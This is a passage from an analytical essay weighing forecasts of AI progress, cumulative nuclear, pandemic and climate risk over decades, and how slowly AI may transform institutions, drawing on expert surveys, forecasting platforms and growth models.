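One forecast covers intermediate futures almost directly. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) asks users of the forecasting website to choose among Aaronson and Barak's worlds, and it resolves at the start of 2050. In July 2025, with 230 participants, the forecast was 11.8% for AI-Fizzle, 27.1% for Futurama, 24.7% for AI-Dystopia, 20% for Singularia and 16.5% for Paperclipalypse. The first three, in which civilisation recognisably continues, added up to about 64%.

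By November 2025, Metaculus forecasters put Futurama at 30.6%, AI-Dystopia at 24.4% and Singularia at 19%, which leaves 26% for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse together. If that 26% was split between them in the same proportion as before, the three worlds with a recognisable civilisation would total about 66%, almost the same as in the earlier forecast.

About 240 volunteers are a weak basis for a forecast, and only 15 more had joined in those four months. Forecasters also can't lose points for wrongly ruling out human extinction, because nobody would be left if it happened. Still, Metaculus users are much more pessimistic than LEAP's experts. They put Paperclipalypse at 16.5% by 2050, whereas the median LEAP expert gave only a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by then, even under rapid progress.

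### Other surveys

In the biggest survey of AI researchers, respondents estimate how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI will be. The survey ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023, 2,778 researchers took part. Respondents divide 100% probability among five options: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad, such as human extinction. Someone who held the two-outcome view would put nearly all of it on the first and last options.

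In 2023, 68% of researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that, on a separate question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median estimate was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. The median estimate leaves 95% for all other outcomes, including both a solved world and an intermediate one.

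Estimates of harm depend heavily on who is asked and what counts as harm. The audience at the public event at Harvard, which attracted people already interested in the subject, gave a median of about 50% on a similar question. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that a panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to be each more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. A catastrophe there means over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of turning catastrophic, there would be an 85% chance that at least one would.

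LEAP's experts are much less pessimistic. They gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that, if such an event happens, it will happen by 2031. Together these imply about a 15% chance of such an event by 2031. Part of the gap may come from different definitions, since thousands of frauds could add up to more than $100 billion in losses without any single event causing that much. But the two panels probably also disagree about how great the danger is.

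Foreign-policy experts were split over whether the future will be multipolar. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published in July 2026, 46% expected only a few actors to be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, and 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups. More than 80% expected fragmented governance. These figures are shares of respondents, not probability estimates. Neither group described a future decided by a single superintelligence.

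Governments may also prolong the intermediate period on purpose. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after Wave 9 closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This would have counted as such a restriction if the models had not already been on the market. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

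### A share reported as a probability

LEAP's best-known early result was partly a mistake. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. But Wave 1 had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* compares this with an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

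A forecaster's probability for a scenario can differ considerably from the share of the panel she expects to choose it. Suppose she thinks rapid progress is 20% likely. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose it anyway. She should then expect 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30% of the panel to choose it. A reader who took this figure for her probability would overstate it by half. Some respondents probably misread the question and gave their own probability instead, so nobody can tell what the average measured. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025.

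The same critique objected to the choice of scenarios. There were only three, and even in the slowest, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee. A LEAP researcher replied that panellists were choosing the best match, so the slowest scenario also covered any slower progress. That is a fair reading of the question, but describing so much progress in the slowest scenario may still have raised panellists' expectations.

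In the slow scenario, AI systems "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems". That is no longer true in mathematics, so the forecasts for slow progress in Waves 9 and 10 describe a scenario that is already out of date in at least one field.

Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to wording. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as being struck by lightning. The LEAP researcher regarded this as a special problem of measuring low probabilities, but the 5 points for other causes are based on such probabilities. The difference between 5 and 3 is therefore too unreliable to support any conclusion.

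None of this directly undermines the Wave 9 and 10 results, because those questions asked for probabilities or quantities, but headlines can still lose detail. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complains that a summary of Wave 5 made superforecasters sound more impressed by AI forecasting than they were. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter.

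### The forecasters' record on AI

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, even though the superforecasters had good records of forecasting world politics.

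Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of later forecasts, including his own as a LEAP panellist. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most, yet AI had reached 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, the median forecast from over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

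Even LEAP's forecasts for the same year have quickly become outdated. In Wave 8, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%) but 20 points too low for a hacking test. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later revised this to about 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment yet.

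Politics has been harder to predict than technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would be like. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that reason in notes to themselves and then act as agents, but also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological blocs. The AI 2027 scenario had China merging its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete with each other.

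### Adjusting the estimates

The simplest correction is to forecast earlier dates for new AI abilities. Progress on FrontierMath took about a fifth of the time Todd had allowed. Applying the same ratio to LEAP's median date for AGI would move it from 2050 to about 2031. That calculation is too mechanical, because AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, while a system that meets LEAP's definition has to do well in every office job. Still, a median in the 2030s seems easier to defend than one in 2050.

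Forecasts of AI's effects on society need a smaller correction, because forecasters did expect capable AI to leave GDP and employment largely unchanged at first. They were similarly cautious in predicting half a million deaths from infectious disease in 2050. Those deaths depend on poverty and clinics, and we have so far learned little about either from fast progress on benchmarks.

The underestimates of AI progress have little effect on the remainder for other causes, because LEAP asked about slow and rapid progress separately. Suppose a forecaster gave the rapid scenario a 25% chance and the slow one 75%. Averaging the medians with those weights gives a 4% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. If the forecaster reversed the weights after seeing the record, that chance would double to 8%, but the remainder would stay at about 5 points. Having badly underestimated the speed of AI is therefore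 a reason to worry much more about AI, but not a reason to worry less about nuclear war.

The Metaculus forecast is more sensitive to faster AI progress. Removing AI-Fizzle and rescaling the other July figures leaves Futurama and AI-Dystopia with a combined 59%. If a third of that moves to Singularia and Paperclipalypse because AI is arriving faster than people thought, 39% remains. Both adjustments are deliberately harsh, since politics could still hold back a technology that works. A reasonable guess is a 40% to 60% chance that people will still be making the main decisions in 2050, though forecasters' poor record on politics means this could be too high or too low.

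## Nuclear, pandemic and climate risk added up over decades

If people are still making the main decisions in 2050, they will have lived through more than two further decades in which a nuclear war or a pandemic could have happened. A risk that looks negligible in any one year can become substantial over decades.

### From yearly to cumulative risk

*Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (Tegmark, 2015) compares the world's nuclear arsenals to a machine with two knobs. One sets how powerful the explosion would be, and the other sets the annual hazard, the probability that the machine goes off in a given year.

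If the annual hazard is *p*, the chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *T* years in a row is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. The chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ

A hazard of 1% a year gives a 9.6% chance of at least one catastrophe over 10 years and a 39.5% chance over 50. While the total is small, multiplying the annual risk *p* by the number of years *T* gives almost the same answer. Over longer periods, multiplication overstates the risk because it also counts second and third catastrophes.

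The formula assumes that every year carries the same risk and that the years are independent. The first assumption matters little. If nine calm years each carry a 0.1% risk and one crisis year carries 1.5%, the total is 2.4%, the same as for ten years at the average of 0.24%. The second assumption is more troublesome, because a near miss might frighten governments into being more careful, or it might leave them more hostile and more heavily armed.

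Risk adds up over repeated crises as it does over years. Carnegie Endowment (2025) quotes an account of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in which the hawks backed whatever was most likely to get the Soviet missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves tried to minimise that risk. A 2% risk of nuclear war might look reasonable in a single crisis, but over ten such crises it adds up to an 18% chance of war.

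### What nuclear experts expect by 2045

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts so far. The researchers asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. Some participants thought so many deaths would require an extensive nuclear exchange targeting major cities, so this threshold leaves out most limited uses of nuclear weapons. The median participant spent nine hours on the study's two surveys.

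The median expert gave a 5% chance and the median superforecaster 1%. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%. The experts answered in spring 2024, about 21 years before the deadline. If the annual risk *p* is constant, then (1 − *p*)²¹ = 0.95, so *p* is about 0.24%. The superforecasters' 1% implies about 0.05% a year.

Much of that risk depends on whether a few particular wars break out. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would make a nuclear catastrophe about 2.3 times as likely. Combined with the 5% median, these figures imply a risk of about 11.5% if China invades and 2.8% if it doesn't. Fighting between Russia and NATO would roughly triple the experts' estimate. By contrast, the median participant's forecast would not change if missile submarines became easier to detect, which is one of the main ways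 AI might weaken deterrence.

Williams and colleagues also asked about six policies. The median expert expected a secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states to cut the risk by 25%, and reviews of each country's safeguards against accidental or mistaken use to cut it by 20%. For all six policies together, the median expert expected a 50% cut and the median superforecaster 42%. Neither group expected governments to act soon, and the median expert gave the crisis network a 15% chance of being adopted.

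*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues for trusting superforecasters over specialists on catastrophic risks, partly because forecasters with lower estimates had been better at predicting other people's answers. Williams and colleagues found some support for this. The third of experts who were worst at predicting their colleagues' median answer gave a median estimate of 25%, against 2% for the best third. But on questions about events before 2030, the experts who predicted their colleagues best tended to give higher estimates of catastrophe. Also, most of the evidence for forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within six months. It seems safer to use both the superforecasters' and the specialists' figures.

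The sample also included few people from Russia, China or the Koreas, and most participants worked in universities and think tanks rather than in governments or armed forces.

### What the years since 1945 can tell us

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the risk of nuclear catastrophe had been a constant 0.24% a year, the chance of 81 years without one would have been 82%. At 0.05% a year it would have been 96%, and at 1% a year 44%, so the record is consistent with all three rates. It is evidence against much higher rates, because at 5% a year the chance would have been under 2%.

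Near misses provide more cases but require another guess, about how likely each was to end in nuclear war. Besides the Cuban crisis, the best known is probably the false alarm of 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. If there have been five comparably serious incidents since 1945, the risk of nuclear war from them averaged about 0.06% a year if each had a 1% chance of causing one, and about 0.6% if each had a 10% chance. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and governments may have kept other incidents secret.

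Experts also disagree about how a near miss affects later risk. About half of the experts in the 2024 study would raise their forecast if a nuclear weapon went off by accident. Roughly 15% of all participants would lower it, because the shock might push governments to act.

### Pandemics, natural and human-caused

Pandemics have a longer record. *Pandemic Risk Management for Public Health Care Schemes* counts one to five per century, three on average. At that rate, the chance of at least one pandemic within 25 years is 53%, but most would be far smaller than a nuclear catastrophe. According to *Pandemic risk*, six influenza pandemics since the 1700s each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, equivalent to 2 to 6 million people in 2017. The 1918 influenza killed far more, between 20 and 100 million people. In a model built for the insurance industry, the chance of another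 influenza outbreak on that scale was 0.5% to 1% a year.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, tried to base such estimates on many more cases. They collected 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, leaving out later ones because vaccines and treatments had changed how epidemics end. The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold, so a constant yearly risk fits pandemics poorly over centuries. Their published probabilities for extreme epidemics are unreliable because the original code contained an error. *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021), which holds their data, includes corrected code that changes those estimates.

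History is a much weaker guide to epidemics that people cause, by accident or on purpose. Research on how AI affects biological risk gives estimates of 0.3% a year without much help from AI and 1.5% a year with it.

| Event | Annual hazard | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe, median superforecaster | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, median expert | 0.24% | 2.4% | 5.9% | 11.5% |
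| Influenza on the scale of 1918, low estimate | 0.5% | 4.9% | 11.8% | 22.2% |
| Influenza on the scale of 1918, high estimate | 1% | 9.6% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Human-caused epidemic, low estimate | 0.3% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 13.9% |
| Human-caused epidemic, high estimate | 1.5% | 14.0% | 31.5% | 53.0% |

### Halving the hazard and doubling the time

The length of an intermediate future affects its total risk about as much as the annual risk does. A nuclear risk of 0.24% a year adds up to 5.9% over 25 years, and half that annual risk adds up to the same total over 50 years. With larger risks the totals are nearly equal. A risk of 1.5% a year adds up to 31.5% over 25 years, and 0.75% a year adds up to 31.4% over 50 years.

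AI might therefore make each year safer without lowering the total risk, if the period also lasts longer. The experts' estimates imply that adopting all six nuclear policies would offset a doubling in the length of the period. The policies would also lower the total risk more over a longer period, by about 1.2 percentage points over 10 years and 5.6 points over 50. The 50-year figure assumes that governments keep the policies in force throughout, and few arms control agreements have lasted that long.

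The period's length depends partly on how fast AI changes institutions, which is very uncertain, but for small hazards the average length is enough to estimate the total risk. If the period is equally likely to last 10 or 50 years, the experts' nuclear hazard gives an average risk of about 7%, compared with about 7.1% if the period is certain to last 30 years.

By the experts' estimate, each year that superintelligence is delayed adds about 0.24 percentage points of nuclear risk. McAleese guessed that alignment work would reduce the risk from AI by much more, one percentage point a year. His guess was also about existential catastrophes, whereas the experts' estimate was about wars that kill 10 million people, most of which humanity would survive. If both guesses are roughly right, nuclear risk alone is a weak reason to hurry.

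### Why climate risk has no constant yearly hazard

Each year of emissions makes every later year warmer, whereas a year without nuclear war leaves the next year's hazard much as it was. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, explain that warming from carbon dioxide is nearly proportional to the total amount people have ever emitted. Their median estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. People emit about 42 billion tonnes a year, and human-caused warming had reached 1.37°C by 2025.

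| Years at current emissions | Carbon dioxide emitted (billion tonnes) | Added warming from it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 420 | 0.2°C |
| 25 | 1,050 | 0.5°C |
| 50 | 2,100 | 0.9°C |

Actual warming has recently been faster, at 0.27°C per decade, because of other greenhouse gases and because cleaner air contains fewer particles that cool the planet. If that pace continued for 50 years, warming would reach about 2.7°C.

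The chance of several regions losing their harvests in the same year depends on how warm the world is by then, so it rises as emissions accumulate. The risks in different years also aren't independent, because if the climate is more sensitive than scientists expect, it will be more sensitive in every year. If each 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 causes 0.6°C of warming, for example, 50 years of current emissions would add about 1.3°C instead of the expected 0.9°C.

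The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Warming of 3°C or more is quite possible, since emissions and the climate's response could each be higher than projected. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had lowered the figure for current policies from 3.1°C to 2.8°C in one year, and changes of method explained part of the improvement in its projections. Estimating the probability of mass death from these temperature forecasts would also require knowing how farms, governments and migrants would cope.

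If the intermediate period lasted only ten years, emissions at the current rate would probably not cause a climate catastrophe within it, but most of the warming they added would remain afterwards unless somebody removed the carbon. UNEP's summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), describes a path on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. That path would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century, nearly eight years of current emissions, and UNEP is unsure whether that is possible. A later superintelligence might manage it, which is one reason to worry less about emissions if the period is short. If the period lasts 50 years, early cuts are especially valuable because they keep every later decade cooler.

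### Estimates that cannot be added together

Surveys of nuclear risk cover very different events. Williams and colleagues list several earlier surveys with the annual hazard each implies. The table below shows the experts' answers alongside Williams and colleagues' own result.

| Survey of experts | Event | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Lugar Survey, 2005 | Any nuclear attack | 2.2% |
| Expert Political Judgment studies, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat | 0.68% |
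| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | Over 10 million deaths | 0.24% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Death of at least a tenth of humanity | 0.11% |

The hazard falls as the event gets worse, as it should, except in the superforecasters' answers. In 2022 they implied a hazard of about 0.05% a year for a nuclear war that kills at least a tenth of humanity. In 2024 superforecasters implied about the same hazard for one that kills 10 million. The second event includes the first and must be more likely, so at least one estimate is probably far from correct.

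Even estimates from the same project can differ considerably. Before the 2024 study came out, Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* gave the project's estimate as about 0.092% a year, based on experts and superforecasters together. At that rate, the risk over 50 years would be 4.5% instead of 11.5%.

Forecasters also disagree about the near future. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collected forecasts of the chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within 12 months. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave 16% in October 2022, and Good Judgment gave 5% in November.

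Critics of forecasting tournaments doubt that such numbers help anyone. *The Probability Conflation* (2023) asks for proof that better probability estimates benefit decision makers, who are often poorly equipped to use them. But some decisions are the same whichever forecast is right. On the superforecasters' figures, a crisis network that cuts a 1% risk by 15% would save an expected 15,000 lives by 2045, even if the war killed only 10 million people. On the experts' figures, it would save 125,000. The network looks worthwhile on both sets of figures if it costs no more than a few hundred million dollars. Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because much deadlier wars probably account for most of the expected harm, but counting those wars would make the network even more valuable.

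Adding different risks together is harder to defend. Over 25 years, the experts' 5.9% for nuclear catastrophe and the lower estimate of 7.2% for human-caused epidemics sum to about 13%, but the two figures count different kinds of disaster. The nuclear figure covers only wars that kill over 10 million people, while the epidemic figure includes epidemics that kill far fewer. Climate risk is given in degrees of warming, with no matching probability to add. A meaningful total would require asking the same people about the same death toll from each cause, and deciding in advance how to count a war that also started an epidemic.

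## How long AI may take to change the institutions that prevent catastrophe

How much nuclear, pandemic and climate risk builds up depends partly on how long AI takes to change the institutions that deal with it. That change may not come as soon as AI is capable enough. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025.

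Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, meaning a tool that people can keep under control and that will transform society over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea. Someone who rejects that claim can still accept their argument about speed, which they say would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

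### Invention, application and adoption

Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Application turns a method into a product. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use the product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption spreads, and it may require new habits, jobs or laws. Narayanan's slide deck, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, lists what slows each stage and how to measure its progress. Like the deck, the table splits diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation.

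| Stage | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Application | Trials with professionals | Products work most of the time, but not reliably |
| Early adoption | Surveys of users | People need time to learn; mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

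AI adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individual people, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still rely on decades-old statistical methods, partly because simple models are easier to test. The software company Epic's more complex model for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its accuracy in the tests came partly from diagnoses doctors had already made.

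Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and armed forces face different pressures. A general who fears that a rival will automate first, for example, may accept a risk that a hospital would refuse. Their evidence is therefore of little use for understanding nuclear command.

Their main historical case is the electrification of factories. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the gains hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years. Owners first had to rearrange whole factories around production lines and reorganise their workers. Around 1900, steam engines still provided about 80% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories. By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, electric motors provided about 78%, according to Devine (1983).

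In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron compared individual manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Those that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that didn't. Better-run firms may have switched first, but the result suggests that part of the national delay came from firms that had not yet switched, even though the technology already worked.

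Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours, because it could lose any number of games without harming anyone. Public systems can change even more slowly than self-driving cars did. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

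### Output limited by the slowest tasks

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from growth theory. He calls the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". He notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

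Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put this into a formula. If *Yᵢ* is the output of task *i*, total output is

*Y* = (Σ *Yᵢ*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, so the inner exponent is negative. If AI made the output of one task infinite, that task's term in the sum would fall to zero, and the other tasks would determine the total.

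With σ = 0.5 and two tasks, the formula becomes *Y* = 1/(1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂). Suppose a company can design two cars a day and build two. Its output on this scale is 1. If AI makes design unlimited, output rises to 2 but no higher, because the company can still build only two cars a day.

More generally, if AI performs without limit the tasks that now account for a share *s* of costs, output grows by a factor of

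(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table applies this to the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for σ.

| Share of the economy AI does without limit | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software) | 1.009 times | 1.02 times |
| 33% (a rough figure for office and other cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times |
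| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times |

Unlimited free office work would therefore make the economy only 19% larger if σ is 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a commentary on the published version of Jones's essay, adds that organisational and political change can also be weak links. Most work to prevent catastrophes depends on both kinds of change.

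Over time, automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. Jones and Tonetti simulate two cases. If AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere start improving as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In a May 2026 talk, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones gave 13% for 2040 in the fast case. The Bayesian Investor blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones expects.

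These simulations rely on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks machines had taken over in past decades. They estimate that machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT's answers indicate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The table above doesn't use ChatGPT's answers, but its results depend heavily on σ.

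### Gradual adoption and fast invention

Most forecasters also expect AI to change the economy gradually. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but the median respondent in every group forecast American economic growth of only 2.5% a year.

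If AI progress is rapid, the economists expect growth of 3.5% by 2050, less than the 5% that LEAP's experts forecast for advanced economies. The economists also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55%. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive, so the surprising pace of AI progress in 2026 doesn't settle much of their dispute.

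The share of American employees who use AI in their jobs has risen steadily. The table shows this share in three surveys by the polling company Gallup. Kemp reports two of them, in *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, and Gallup reports the third.

| Use of AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 28% | 32% |
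| A few times a year or more | 45% | 50% | 53% |

If the share of employees who use AI daily keeps growing by six percentage points a year, it will reach half in about 2032. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

Software, mathematics and parts of AI research have moved much faster. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 view that AI's effect on real software engineering was probably modest is therefore out of date. By September 2026, AI had almost reached the level in mathematics that Todd forecast for 2030. But programmers can often test code in minutes and a computer can check a formal proof, so AI can fail thousands of times without hurting anyone,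 whereas nobody can test a missile-warning system against a real attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, since they never predicted that AI's abilities would stop improving. That is consistent, but it makes the view hard to test. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. The speed at which AI takes over consequential decisions would be a better test than another benchmark. Their newsletter cites a survey in which 12% of American doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023, and newer figures of this kind would help test their view.

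### Three projects and how long they took

With σ = 0.5, output grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). A project speeds up by the same factor if a share *s* of its time disappears. If design takes three years of a ten-year project, an AI that does the design instantly cuts the project to seven years, making it about 1.4 times as fast. Any further speedup has to come from shortening the other seven years.

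| Task | Real cases | What thinking can shorten | What thinking can't shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a nuclear warning system | US missile-warning satellites (SBIRS): contract in 1996, first dedicated satellite launched in 2011, last in 2022 | Design, software, simulated attacks, the search for faults | Making and launching satellites; running the old and new systems side by side; training crews |
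| Building and licensing vaccine capacity | Flu vaccine factory in Holly Springs, North Carolina: opened in 2009, licensed for commercial production in 2014 | Design of the vaccine and the production process, paperwork | Growing and testing batches, inspections, waiting for volunteers' immune systems to respond |
| Replacing power plants and grids | Two reactors at Vogtle, Georgia: licence application in 2008, in service in 2023 and 2024. SunZia power line: application in 2008, construction from 2023 | Engineering, choice of route, environmental analysis | Pouring concrete, making transformers, hearings, agreement with landowners |

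If design and software work took up a third of the 15 years, the first warning satellite would still have needed ten years even if AI had done that work instantly. Some of the remaining delay is useful, because crews who have run a new system alongside the old one for a year or two are much more likely to recognise errors like the one in June 1980, when a faulty chip made American warning computers show a missile attack that wasn't happening.

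Vaccines show even more clearly how little time design can take. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within about two days after the virus's genetic sequence was published in January 2020. Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested Covid vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, that December. Nearly all of the eleven months went on testing and production. Pfizer gave volunteers two doses of either the vaccine or a placebo, three weeks apart, and then had to wait until enough of them fell ill to compare the two groups. AI could help more before an outbreak, for instance by designing vaccines against whole families of viruses, so that early trials are over before anyone needs the vaccines.

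A solar farm can be built in about a year once it has a site, permits and a grid connection. Building power lines and retiring existing plants take longer. If coal plants run for 40 years, their ages are evenly spread, and owners replace them only when they wear out, half will still be running after 20 years. AI could make clean power so cheap that owners close old plants early. It would help less where progress depends on agreement between people with different interests, such as when a landowner doesn't want pylons.

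### Robots, emergencies and attackers

AI might learn to do physical work as well as mental work. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once machines can do every task, because no weak links remain. If the number of robots doubled every year, ten thousand would become about ten million in ten years. If it doubled every six months, that would take five years. Robots could then build power plants and vaccine factories much faster. But people would have to build the first robot factories, along with mines and power lines that need their own permits. Vaccine trials would also still have to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond, which robots can't speed up.

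A serious objection to the durations in the table is that some of the delay was a choice, since governments can waive rules in an emergency. During the Covid pandemic, regulators let companies overlap stages of vaccine testing, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Germany opened its first import terminal for liquefied natural gas in December 2022, less than ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine, by passing a special law and hiring a floating terminal.

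But haste can lead to mistakes, as it did in 2021, when workers at a Baltimore factory contaminated a batch of Covid vaccine and ruined up to 15 million doses. Governments also tend to use emergency powers only after a danger has become obvious. That can work for a pandemic, which spreads over months, but a missile warning system has to be ready before an attack. As a rough guess, replacing a warning system or much of a national grid could take five to twenty years, even with excellent AI. Finishing near the low end of that range would require both robots to do the construction and a government that treats the job as urgent.

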